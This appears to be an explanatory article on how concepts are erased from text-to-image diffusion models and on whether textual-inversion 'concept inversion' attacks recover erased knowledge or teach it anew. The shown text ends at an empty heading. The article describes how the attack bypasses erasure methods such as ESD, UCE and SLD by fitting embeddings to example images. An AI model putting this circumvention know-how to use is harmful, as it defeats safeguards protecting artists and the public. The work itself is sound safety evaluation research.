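# Do embedding attacks on erased image generators recover old knowledge or teach the concept anew?

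## How concepts are erased from image generators and how an embedding attack brings them back

Concept erasure means changing a trained text-to-image model, or the way it samples pictures, so that prompts naming a chosen concept no longer produce it. The concept may be an artist's style, a kind of object, a person's likeness or explicit content. Developers use erasure because leaving the concept out of the training data would mean training the model again from the beginning. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such retraining, of the openly released generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data, took 150,000 GPU-hours. It also reports that the retrained model still produced some explicit content despite the filtering.

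Editing a finished model takes far less computation than retraining it, but the edit may not remove the concept. A model that no longer draws a French horn on request may have lost what it had learned about French horns, or it may only have stopped responding to those two words. Researchers have tried to find out by searching for other inputs that bring the concept back. In 2023 one such search worked, at least in part, against seven erasure methods, and many people concluded that the models had kept the knowledge. Whether they were right depends on how much information about the concept the search itself supplied.

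### From noise to picture

Erasure research has mostly focused on latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Stable Diffusion is based on this design. An autoencoder compresses a picture $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and can expand latents back into pictures. A text encoder turns a prompt into vectors. The denoiser, a large network between the two, generates the picture in latent form.

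Generation begins with a random array called the starting noise. The denoiser takes the array and the encoded prompt and predicts which part of the array is noise. The sampler removes some of that noise and returns the result to the denoiser. These steps repeat until a clean latent remains, which the autoencoder expands into an image.

The denoiser learns this from captioned pictures. During training, the program compresses a picture, adds a known quantity of random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent, and has the denoiser guess $\epsilon$ from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ (which fixes how much noise there is) and the caption $y$. The training loss is the average squared error of the guess:

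$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the denoiser and $\tau_\theta$ is the text encoder. The loss has no term for individual concepts. The model's "knowledge" of French horns is a disposition spread over its weights. When the text calls for a horn, the denoiser predicts noise that, once removed, leaves brass tubing in the image. Erasure is hard to do and hard to check because the model has no separate entry for the concept that could be looked up and deleted.

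The text acts on the picture through cross-attention. The text encoder first splits the prompt into words or pieces of words and looks up a vector for each one in a table. That vector is the word's embedding. The encoder then processes the whole sequence into vectors $\tau_\theta(y)$ that take account of context. At many layers of the denoiser, matrices project the encoded text into keys and values, and another matrix projects the half-finished picture into queries:

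$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau_\theta(y), \quad V = W_V\,\tau_\theta(y), \qquad \text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's internal representation of the picture at that layer and $d$ is a scaling constant. The match between queries and keys decides which regions of the picture a word bears on, and the values determine what it contributes there. This remains the usual arrangement: *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes cross-attention as a fundamental building block of many state-of-the-art diffusion generators.

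After training, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the same for every prompt. They are linear maps, so they apply to any vector of the right length, even one that does not come from a word in the vocabulary. Erasure methods that edit these matrices and attacks that feed in unusual vectors both act on the same mapping.

One more piece of machinery matters, because some erasure methods consist of nothing else. At each step the sampler usually runs the denoiser twice, once with the encoded prompt $c$ and once with no prompt, and exaggerates the difference by a factor $\alpha > 1$:

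$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

This is classifier-free guidance. It pushes the picture towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from no prompt, and reversing its sign can push the picture away from a concept.

### Three ways to erase

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and intervention at sampling time. One well-known example of each follows.

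Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, fine-tunes the denoiser away from the concept. It needs only the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model, $\theta^*$, supplies the lesson, and the copy under training, $\theta$, learns to predict what the original would predict if guidance pointed the wrong way. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), a later erasure paper, gives the loss in one line. With $\epsilon^*_c$ for the frozen copy's prediction when it receives the concept's name, and $\epsilon^*_\varnothing$ for its prediction with no prompt, that line comes to

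$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \big((1+\eta)\,\epsilon^*_\varnothing - \eta\,\epsilon^*_c\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ is the encoded name of the concept, and $\eta$ is the strength of the push. The variant ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, prompts naming him no longer produced his style, and other artists' styles barely changed. ESD-u changes the other layers, and it removed traces of Van Gogh from many styles at once. Gandikota and colleagues wrote of the method in general that it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

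Unified Concept Editing (UCE) skips training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve directly for new key and value matrices. For a set $E$ of concepts to erase, each with a harmless stand-in $c_i^*$, and a set $P$ of concepts to keep, the new matrix $W$ minimizes

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

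After the edit, the name of a painter such as Kelly McKernan produces the keys and values that "art" produced before. The edit takes less than a minute. When a single name is erased, the new matrix differs from the old one by a rank-one matrix, so the edit changes the output only for inputs that have a component along one particular direction.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the weights alone and alters the sampling. At each step it subtracts from the guidance a further term $\gamma$:

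$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) - \gamma\big]$$

The factor $\mu$ sets the strength of guidance, and the size of $\gamma$ depends on how close the denoiser's prediction for the prompt is to its prediction for the forbidden concept. Negative prompting is a simpler, related method that replaces the prediction for no prompt with the prediction for the unwanted concept, so that guidance leads away from that concept. Anyone who has a copy of the model can switch off the steering in either method.

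ESD and UCE are three years old and still used as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) compares against both, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE because it needs no retraining and suits any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. Both methods' objectives specify what the model should do when given the concept's *name*, but not what it should do when given some other vector that nobody anticipated.

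### Fitting a new word to pictures

The attack on erased models grew out of a method called textual inversion. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word* to let people generate images of things that no caption describes well enough, such as their own cat or their child's toy. Textual inversion adds one made-up word to the model's dictionary and then searches for the embedding that this word should have.

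The search reuses the training loss. The program takes one of the user's pictures, compresses it, adds noise, and gives the denoiser a neutral prompt such as "a photo of S", where S is the made-up word. The denoiser guesses the noise. The program works out how the guess would have improved had the embedding of S been slightly different, and shifts the embedding accordingly. After some thousands of rounds it arrives at

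$$v_* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y_v)) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

where $y_v$ is the prompt with the vector $v$ in the place of S. The formula looks almost the same as the training loss, and the difference lies in what may move. In training, the program adjusts the weights. In textual inversion the denoiser and the text encoder stay frozen, and the only thing that changes is $v$, a single vector.

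The user supplies the pictures, and Gal and colleagues typically used three to five. Textual inversion needs them because it fits the vector to them, adjusting it in whatever way helps the denoiser reconstruct those particular pictures. Gal and colleagues expected this reconstruction task to make the embedding capture fine visual details unique to the concept. With the resulting embedding, they could put a particular patterned teapot into new scenes, with colour patterns that human captions had failed to convey.

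The teapot in a finished picture must come from the model's weights and the learned vector, since the user's photographs are no longer present at generation time and the starting noise is random. The weights hold a great deal about teapots in general, and the vector holds something about this particular one. The paper describes the method both as "finding" new words in the embedding space, which suggests that the vector points to a place that was already there, and as "injecting" the concept into the vocabulary, which suggests that the concept came from outside. The difference doesn't matter to someone who wants a picture of a teapot, but it matters a great deal when the same procedure is used to test what a model has forgotten.

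### The result that opened the debate

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, used textual inversion to attack erased models. In their procedure, called concept inversion, they run textual inversion on an erased model with example pictures of the erased concept, then check whether the new word makes the model draw that concept. They assume the attacker has the erased model's weights, knows which erasure method produced it, and has moderately large computing power and a collection of example pictures, which an image search can supply.

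Pham and colleagues don't let this attacker change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough examples would trivially bring back the concept. Fine-tuning on pictures of French horns would prove nothing about what the erased model had retained, since the pictures could have taught it French horns anew. Freezing the weights is supposed to remove that worry, but the attacker still runs an optimizer on pictures of the concept and stores the result in the input instead of the weights.

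The study used 6 pictures for a style, 25 for a person and 30 for an object, which is few by the standards of training but more than the three to five of the original method. The original model was Stable Diffusion 1.4. The study covered ESD, UCE, SLD, the negative prompt and three more fine-tuning methods. Forget-Me-Not weakens the denoiser's attention to the concept's words. Ablating Concepts trains the model to generate a substitute, such as a broader category, when prompted with the concept's name. Selective Amnesia trains the model to generate substitute pictures while protecting the weights that matter for everything else.

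For objects, the researchers used the ten classes of Imagenette, which are easily recognized things such as churches, golf balls and French horns. They generated 500 pictures for each test and counted how often a standard image classifier ranked the right class first. For people, they used two film actors and a celebrity detector. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifier or detector recognized, first when the prompt named the concept and then when it used the fitted word.

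| Erasure method | Weights changed? | Objects, named | Objects, attacked | Persons, named | Persons, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 77.9 | – | 90.9 | – |
| ESD | yes | 0.2 | 60.1 | 0.4 | 60.7 |
| UCE | yes | 2.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 62.3 |
| Forget-Me-Not | yes | 3.9 | 44.6 | 0.3 | 47.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | yes | 0.04 | 45.5 | 1.9 | 76.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | yes | 10.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 67.1 |
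| Negative prompt | no | 28.6 | 76.2 | 44.7 | 73.2 |
| SLD (medium strength) | no | 23.0 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 72.3 |

The attack raised average object accuracy across the seven methods from 9.89% to 57.94%. For persons, Pham and colleagues report a rise from 8.15% to 67.13%, but the second figure averages only four of the methods, and the mean for all seven is 65.6%. For styles, they asked 50 people to compare generated pictures with real works and rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style was the same. The mean rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7.

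The conference version, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), gives different figures from the same measurements, with 13.68% and 68.8% for objects and 12.52% and 67.13% for persons. They differ because they are averages over only ESD, UCE, the negative prompt and SLD, the four methods that fitted into its main text.

SLD and negative prompts need separate treatment because they leave the weights unchanged, so the model still holds the concept. Plain textual inversion failed against both, and the researchers had to change the objective. They fitted the new word so that the steered sampler would predict the same noise as the unsteered one does for the concept's own name, which means the target came from the model's own knowledge. Success here shows that the steering can be bypassed, but not whether an edit removed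 anything. Excluding these two methods, the attack still raises the mean for objects from about 3.5% to 50%, which is a very large effect.

The attack's results are also uneven. Against UCE, it brought French horns from 0.4% to 99.4%, matching the original model's 99.3%, but it brought golf balls only from 0.2% to 18.6%, compared with 96.2% for the original. Churches and English springer spaniels stayed at zero under Forget-Me-Not. Pham and colleagues attribute such failures to damage, since the models in question also drew unrelated things badly, and they had to choose Forget-Me-Not's settings for objects themselves. They may be right about the damage, but their statement that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong for a mean of 58%, compared with 78% for the original model.

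In some cases the attack produced the erased concept better than the original model did. Raters found the styles in the attacked pictures more convincing than those in the original model's pictures, and under ESD the fitted vector gave recognizable churches 87.4% of the time, against 79.6% for the word "church" in the original model. An edit meant to remove churches is unlikely to have made the model better at producing them. The fitted vector may be a more effective prompt than the ordinary word, or it may carry details of the thirty photographs. In both cases the example pictures contributed to the result.

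Pham and colleagues concluded that erasure is a kind of input filtering, in which the methods suppress the concept for the texts their designers had in mind while the concept persists in the model under other embeddings. They called post hoc erasure "a false sense of security". As a statement about security, this holds up well for the methods they tested. A person with the weights and an image search could get the erased pictures out, and it hardly matters to a living artist how. Developers took the warning seriously and have since produced stronger methods. Kim and Qi list several, including RACE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and RECE, that search for hostile inputs during erasure and work against those as well.

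The same numbers less directly support the claim about what the model retained. Every success in the table came from an attacker who already had pictures of the concept and fitted an input to them. Pham and colleagues recognized this problem and tested textual inversion on concepts that were scarce in or absent from the training data, where it worked markedly worse. But the experiment on erased models cannot by itself distinguish between two explanations. The edit may have cut the link between the words "French horn" and knowledge that stayed in the weights, and the optimizer found another input that reaches that knowledge. Or the knowledge may have been gone or badly damaged, and the optimizer encoded enough information about French horns in the new vector for a capable generator to draw one.

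## The objection, and what recovery and teaching each predict

The objection to concept inversion is that the same procedure can teach a model something new. A user can fit a new word to five photographs of their own cat and then generate an oil painting of that cat, although the model didn't know the cat beforehand. On this view, bringing back French horns the same way doesn't by itself show that the erased model still knew them.

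*Recovery* means that the attack reaches concept-specific information still held in the erased model's weights. *Teaching* means that the attack takes the concept from the example pictures and supplies it to the model through the optimized input. An attack may do some of each.

An attack could teach an erased model to draw a French horn without the fitted vector holding a complete description of one. The model can still draw trumpets, coils of pipe and polished brass, so the vector may only have to specify how to combine them. Even thorough erasure wouldn't prevent this, because a model that had lost everything specific to French horns would still be a capable generator. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the vector's capacity, meaning how much it can change what a frozen model draws.

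One reply doesn't depend on capacity. The model has already seen many cats, so the fitted word only has to add what makes the cat in the photographs different. If erasure removed French horns altogether, the model no longer has that category to build on. Success with pets and teapots therefore doesn't prove that textual inversion can teach a missing category. Only a test on a model that lacks the category could show that.

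Pham and colleagues had this worry about their own attack, so they tested textual inversion on concepts that were scarce in or absent from the training data. They saw that success there would also be a problem beyond their study, because leaving a concept's pictures out of the training data would not reliably keep a model from generating it either. The method did much worse on those concepts, so they treated it as a reliable detector of knowledge left in the model.

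Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the objection, though they are writing about language models. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, they argue that some tests of forgetting end up "re-teaching the model during testing". They estimated that the optimized prompt in one well-known attack could hold about as much information as the answers it brought back. But the attackers had fitted that prompt to fewer than ten questions and tested it on nearly 1,300, so most of the answers can hardly have come from the fitting. Feng and colleagues also fitted a prompt to seven questions, using a model that had memorized the whole test. This prompt raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They read this as injected knowledge, but the prompt may have just made the ordinary model better at multiple-choice questions.

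Researchers on language models can at least separate the information they supply from the information they test. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) assumes in its relearning tests that the new training data contains no direct information about the test questions. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) builds this separation into its procedure. The developers pick a set of independent facts for the model to forget. The attacker retrains the model on some of them, $T$, and then tests it on the others, $V$. If the facts in $V$ come back, they must have been in the weights, because $T$ contains no information about them.

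This holds only if training on $T$ wouldn't improve the score on $V$ in a model that had never seen either set. Feng and colleagues showed that this condition can fail. They took a language model that predated a popular benchmark about fictitious authors, trained it on some of the questions, and found that it did significantly better on the rest. The questions evidently shared patterns that made some answers predictable.

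Concept inversion has no such separation. The attacker supplies thirty pictures of French horns and then checks whether the model draws a French horn. One French horn looks much like another, so the pictures supply most of what the model needs to pass this test. The remaining option is to run the same attack on a *never-trained model*, a working generator whose training data did not contain the concept.

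### Three questions inside one

"Is the concept still there?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ.

*Can any input make the model draw the concept?* This test is very easy to pass, because the starting noise is also an input. With *noise inversion*, a researcher can compute a starting noise from which the model reproduces a given picture. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *TINA+* that this kind of search can succeed even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about any concept. If the search over inputs is free enough, every model may pass, erased or not.

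A claim that a concept has been removed is a claim that the weights hold no information specific to it. Pham and colleagues quote the promise made for ESD, the fine-tuning method, "to permanently remove" concepts from the weights. Information counts only if it is specific to the concept, because any model that has learned trumpets and tubas holds much that also applies to French horns. Researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether concept-specific information remains.

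*Is the concept cheaper to elicit than it would be from a never-trained model?* The cost might be the number of example pictures, the number of fitted vectors, the length of a prompt or the number of optimization steps. Feng and colleagues recommend a measure of this sort for language models, called the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\mathrm{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Here $y$ is a text, $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model $M$ produce it exactly, and the bars stand for length. If a ten-token prompt yields a two-hundred-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the weights. A visual concept has no exact counterpart to $y$, since no single image counts as *the* French horn, but the reasoning still applies because the model must supply whatever the input doesn't. Comparing how much input the erased model needs with how much a model never trained on the concept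 needs then accounts for what any capable generator could supply from its general knowledge.

A model never trained on French horns might draw a passable one from a detailed enough input, although its weights hold nothing specific to French horns. An erased model might hold such information in a form that no known attack can reach. The concept might even be harder to bring back in an erased model than in one never trained on it, because ESD pushes the model away from the concept. But a model that avoids French horns in particular still carries information about them.

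### Why retraining sets the standard

The never-trained model comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Feng and colleagues describe three goals. *Exact* unlearning aims for a model equivalent to one trained from the start on everything except the data to be forgotten. *Approximate* unlearning aims to make that data's influence statistically small. *Heuristic* unlearning aims only to stop the model from producing the unwanted content. Concept erasure methods mostly train for something like the heuristic goal, while describing the result as permanent removal suggests the exact one.

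The exact standard exists partly for legal reasons. The EU's data protection law and similar laws elsewhere let people ask for their personal data to be deleted, and a model that was never trained on the data necessarily satisfies such a request. Pham and colleagues use the same standard when they say unlearning should make a model "behave as though a specific set of training data was never presented".

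The standard is also attainable, because it requires only that the erased model have no advantage from having once seen French horns. It doesn't require that the model be unable to draw one under any conditions, which might be impossible for a generator that can draw other brass instruments. Running the same test on a model never trained on French horns is therefore a good *negative control*, because that model is known to lack the concept and any success is a false positive.

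Meeting this standard takes a lot of computation. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) applies it to small and medium-sized language models, with a matched retrained model for each of 45 combinations of model and random seed. It also repeats the retraining independently, which is sensible because two training runs on the same data don't give quite the same model. Doing this with a generator the size of Stable Diffusion would be a major undertaking. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) finds the retrained baseline hard to audit and proposes instead that an observer who sees the model's outputs should be unable to infer what the forgotten data contributed beyond the remaining data.

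The training pictures for a concept are also hard to identify. A request to delete data specifies particular files, but nobody has a list of every picture with a French horn in it, and many will be orchestra photographs whose captions don't mention one. Retraining without these pictures would also remove only their influence. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) mentions retraining as a possible way to remove that influence, but adds that a model may generate problematic images that were never in its training set.

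### What each reading predicts

The recovery and teaching explanations both predict that concept inversion will often work on an erased model. Their predictions should differ when a researcher changes the model or the input.

| Test | Expected if the attack recovers | Expected if the attack teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same attack on a never-trained model | It fails or does much worse | It does about as well |
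| Leave less room in the input, with one vector, a few tokens or readable words | It still works, because the input only has to point to the concept | It gets worse, because the input has to describe the concept |
| Give the fitted embedding to the original model | It works | It probably works too |
| Compare erasure methods | Success depends on how much of the concept each method left behind | Success depends on how well each erased model still draws in general |

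The model never trained on the concept gives the clearest contrast, if it otherwise matches the erased model. A small or poorly trained control might fail to produce the concept because it can't draw much of anything, and its failure would look like evidence for recovery.

Shrinking the input tests the readings less directly, because even ordinary words can teach. "A coiled brass instrument with a wide flared bell" describes a French horn without naming it, and a model never trained on French horns might produce something similar from that description. Still, the less information the input contains, the less of the result teaching can explain. One of Feng and colleagues' two principles for future tests, *minimal information injection*, is that evaluators should put in as little information as they can, whether they use prompts or change the weights.

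Successful transfer to the original model hardly favours recovery or teaching, because both predict it. Pham and colleagues found that embeddings fitted on erased models also work on the original Stable Diffusion, and took this as further evidence that erasure merely moves a concept to a new place among the embeddings. But an erased model is an edited copy of the original, and the two respond to most inputs in similar ways. A vector that describes a Van Gogh painting in terms the copy can use should therefore also work in the original, which still has the painter's style.

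Differences between erasure methods are harder to interpret. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) propose that methods work in one of two ways. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit steers generation away from the concept and may leave the underlying knowledge intact. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes the concept unlikely however the model is prompted. They expect destruction to withstand attacks better but do more harm to neighbouring concepts.

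That fits recovery well, but teaching predicts the same pattern. A model that has become worse at drawing in general is also harder to teach, so it will resist the attack whether or not any knowledge of the concept survives. A fairer comparison would measure how well each erased model learns an unrelated new concept through textual inversion. If two models learn the new concept equally well but the erased concept comes back in only one, general damage can't explain the difference.

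### What a success is worth

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says how far a successful attack should change anyone's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{retained} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{retained})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{concept retained})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{concept absent})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds that the model had kept the concept before the attack. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the attack works on models that have the concept divided by how often it works on models that don't. A high success rate gives only the numerator of that ratio.

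An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the bottom half. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90 out of 100 models known to hold a concept, and that before the attack there is a 50% chance that a particular erased model has kept the concept.

| Success on models that lack the concept | Likelihood ratio of a success | Chance of retention after a success | Chance of retention after a failure |
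|---|---|---|---|
| 85 in 100 | 1.06 | 51% | 40% |
| 50 in 100 | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 10 in 100 | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99% | 9% |

If the attack succeeds on 85% of negative controls, a success raises the probability that the erased model retained the concept only from 50% to 51%. With a control rate of 10%, the same result makes retention very likely. Success is therefore much stronger evidence of retention when the attack rarely works on models without the concept. The last column assumes that the attack succeeds on 90% of models that hold the concept. That rate could be much lower for an erased model, where the knowledge may be hard to reach, and a failure would then be weaker evidence that the concept is gone.

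Published results can't be put directly into this formula. Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacked outputs that a classifier recognizes as the erased concept. Pham and colleagues generated 500 pictures from one fitted word, which told them a lot about that word but was still only one attack. To estimate how often an attack succeeds without the concept, researchers have to repeat the whole fitting on several models never trained on the concept, or for several absent concepts, with the same number of pictures and the same classifier.

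The prior odds that a model retained the concept deserve more attention than they usually get. SLD and negative prompts leave the weights alone, so retention is certain before any attack. Retention is likely for UCE, since it would be surprising if a rank-one change to the key and value matrices had removed everything the rest of the denoiser had learned about French horns. The case for retention in UCE depends at least as much on how the edit works as on evidence from concept inversion. Retention is less clear for methods that retrain most of the denoiser, and the negative control matters most for these methods.

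### Where researchers stand

Pham and colleagues argue that erased concepts remain in the model's weights and can be reached with new embeddings. This goes further than the observation that some input makes the model generate images of those concepts.

Rusanovsky and colleagues use a broader notion of memory. They say a model has forgotten an image if it can no longer generate that image "with a reasonable likelihood", and has forgotten a concept if this is true of every image of the concept. They count an image as remembered whether it was in the training data or the model can produce it by generalizing, so a model never trained on French horns could remember them. This definition is consistent, and requiring a likely starting noise rules out the most far-fetched inputs. But it concerns what the model can be made to produce. They also conclude that information about the erased concept persists,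 which doesn't follow without a comparison with a model that never had the information.

Lu and colleagues worry instead that a concept's absence from the output proves very little. A diffusion model given a meaningless string still produces a coherent picture, so you can't tell from a coherent picture of something else whether the model has lost the concept or is avoiding it. They therefore run several kinds of test, and they treat successful textual inversion as a sign of leftover knowledge. Their ideal for true removal is that the model "should no longer generate the concept under any circumstances". A retrained model might not meet that ideal, because if textual inversion can teach a concept, a model could fail their test without having retained anything.

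Xiang and colleagues accept that a picture resembling the concept proves nothing by itself, since their own kind of search can produce one from an untrained network. They still argue that most erasure cuts the link between text and image but leaves the visual knowledge in place. They try to show this by using an empty prompt and restricting the search to starting noises that behave as noise should in a diffusion model. However, an untrained network is an easier control to pass than the models the objection is about, which draw very well but were never trained on the concept, because an untrained network can't draw anything.

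The newest and most cautious position is in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* by Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), who intervene inside the denoiser and leave the prompt unchanged. They record how the original model's internal activity differs between matched prompts, such as two that describe the same scene but name a cat in one and a dog in the other. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses this activity as a combination of a few features, to pick out the features that respond to the concept and that weakened after erasure. They then add the original model's values for those features to the erased model's activity while it generates a picture.

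Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure carries information about the concept over from the original model. They conclude only that some erased models respond to this information, and they leave open three explanations. Erasure may have weakened the concept without removing it, it may have blocked one route to the concept that the intervention bypasses, or the erased model may be building the concept from the supplied information. They compare their intervention with random ones of matched size, which shows that the effect depends on the signal's cat-related content and not just on disturbing the model. This comparison can't show that the erased model contributed any knowledge of cats, because the random signals also lack the information that could teach the concept. Shi and colleagues also limit their conclusions from failures to the particular signal and strength they tried.

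Much of this dispute doesn't matter for security, since a forbidden picture does the same harm wherever the knowledge came from. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where most of Pham's co-authors worked, presented their study as exposing shortcomings in methods meant to make image generators safer for public use. If the attack also succeeds on the negative control, a model never trained on the concept, that is bad news for security, because even leaving the concept out of training wouldn't stop this attacker.

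How a developer should respond depends on whether the attack recovers the concept or teaches it. If the weights still hold the concept, better erasure could help. If the attack can teach the concept to any capable generator, better erasure won't stop it, and the developer would have to restrict access to the weights and the embedding input or check the generated images.

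## How far an optimized input can drive a frozen generator

The teaching explanation assumes that a generator with fixed weights can produce something it never learned if someone optimizes its input well enough. Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) ran an early test of this in *Image2StyleGAN*. They used StyleGAN, an older kind of generator that turns a vector into a picture in a single pass, and their copy had trained only on photographs of human faces. They searched for inputs that would make it reproduce 25 pictures of faces, cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The faces came out best, but the generator also reproduced the cars and paintings fairly well.

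### Cars from a generator of faces

The search worked only when the input had enough dimensions. StyleGAN normally uses one vector of 512 numbers for all its layers, and fitting that vector gave poor results even for faces. When Abdal and colleagues gave each of the 18 layers its own vector, 9,216 numbers in all, the remaining error was about 0.31 for faces, 1.27 for cars and 3.45 for paintings, in the paper's units.

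The same search failed on a StyleGAN with random weights, so the weights mattered too. But the generator didn't need to be trained on cars to reproduce them. Abdal and colleagues also tried StyleGANs trained on cars, cats and bedrooms, and these reproduced pictures less well than the face generator, which they attributed to the lower quality of the training pictures. They judged a handful of pictures by eye, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a generator's general drawing ability can matter more than training on the subject.

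Reproducing one picture of a car doesn't show that a generator can produce cars in general. When Abdal and colleagues blended the inputs for two pictures of different kinds, the outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They conjectured that the generator's early layers still produce a face and the later layers paint over it. Blending the inputs for two faces gave convincing new faces, but blending those for two non-face pictures failed. Concept inversion has to do more than reproduce one picture, because Pham and colleagues judged it by new pictures generated from random starting noise.

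*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2018) fits the weights of an untrained network to a single picture while the random input stays fixed. It is often raised as a further precedent because it gets natural-looking pictures from a network that has had no training. But it shows how much the weights of an image network can absorb, which makes it closer to the fine-tuning that Pham and colleagues ruled out than to fitting an input.

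Textual inversion fits a small input vector. Gal and colleagues acknowledged that this vector often captured only a concept's general character and missed its precise shape. Fitting two or three vectors didn't clearly improve the reconstructions and made the concept harder to place in new scenes. French horns depend heavily on shape, so they may be harder to teach than a painter's style.

### When a prompt can only select

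Most of the theory comes from language models, where *soft prompting* is the counterpart of textual inversion. An optimizer fits a few vectors that are placed before the user's text, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Prefix-tuning* is a stronger version that inserts fitted vectors at every attention layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that fitting vectors only at the input performed significantly worse.

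Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what one fitted vector $s$ can do inside an attention layer. Without it, the layer's output at position $i$ is $t_i$, a weighted average of the values at the other positions. With it, position $i$ gives a share $a_i$ of its attention to $s$, and the output becomes

$$t_i' = a_i\,W_V s + (1 - a_i)\,t_i$$

The fitted vector therefore pushes the output in one fixed direction, $W_V s$, by an amount that varies with the position. It can't change how position $i$ divides the rest of its attention, so if the layer attends more to one word than to another, no prefix can reverse that order within the layer. A prefix of $n$ vectors can push in at most $n$ independent directions. Retraining the weights can reverse the order and isn't limited to $n$ directions.

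Petrov and colleagues then tested how much this matters in very small transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order. It scored 0% on descending order with a fitted prefix and 85% after its weights were retrained. Another had learned four tasks but had no way of telling which one to do, and a prefix of one vector brought it to at least 90% on whichever task they chose.

A third experiment used a prefix of twelve vectors and two tasks that the model had never seen. The model reached 93% accuracy on sorting the digits and then adding one to each, which combines two of the four tasks it already knew. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times that digit occurs, which requires a skill it had not learned from any of the four.

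Whether an attacker could teach French horns to a thoroughly erased model depends on which of these two tasks drawing a French horn resembles. A fitted vector may be enough if the model only has to combine parts it can already draw, but it should fail if drawing a horn takes an operation the erased model can't perform. Many visual concepts look more like the first case, although nobody has shown this by extrapolating from sorted digits.

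Petrov and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Pham's. They argue that prompts are unlikely to give a model new behaviour, so the success of adversarial prompts indicates that alignment training masks unwanted skills instead of removing them. Their own sort-and-add-one result weakens that inference, because a fitted prefix produced a behaviour that the model had never shown, using parts it already had. A successful prompt shows that the model had the parts, which nobody doubts in the case of French horns.

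Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, find a similar limit with a different argument. They treat a trained model as a Bayesian predictor over the tasks in its training, and a prompt as evidence about which of those tasks is the current one. A prompt can therefore only shift probability among tasks that the predictor already treats as possible. For some target tasks no prompt is good enough, and only changing the weights will help.

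### When a prompt can do anything

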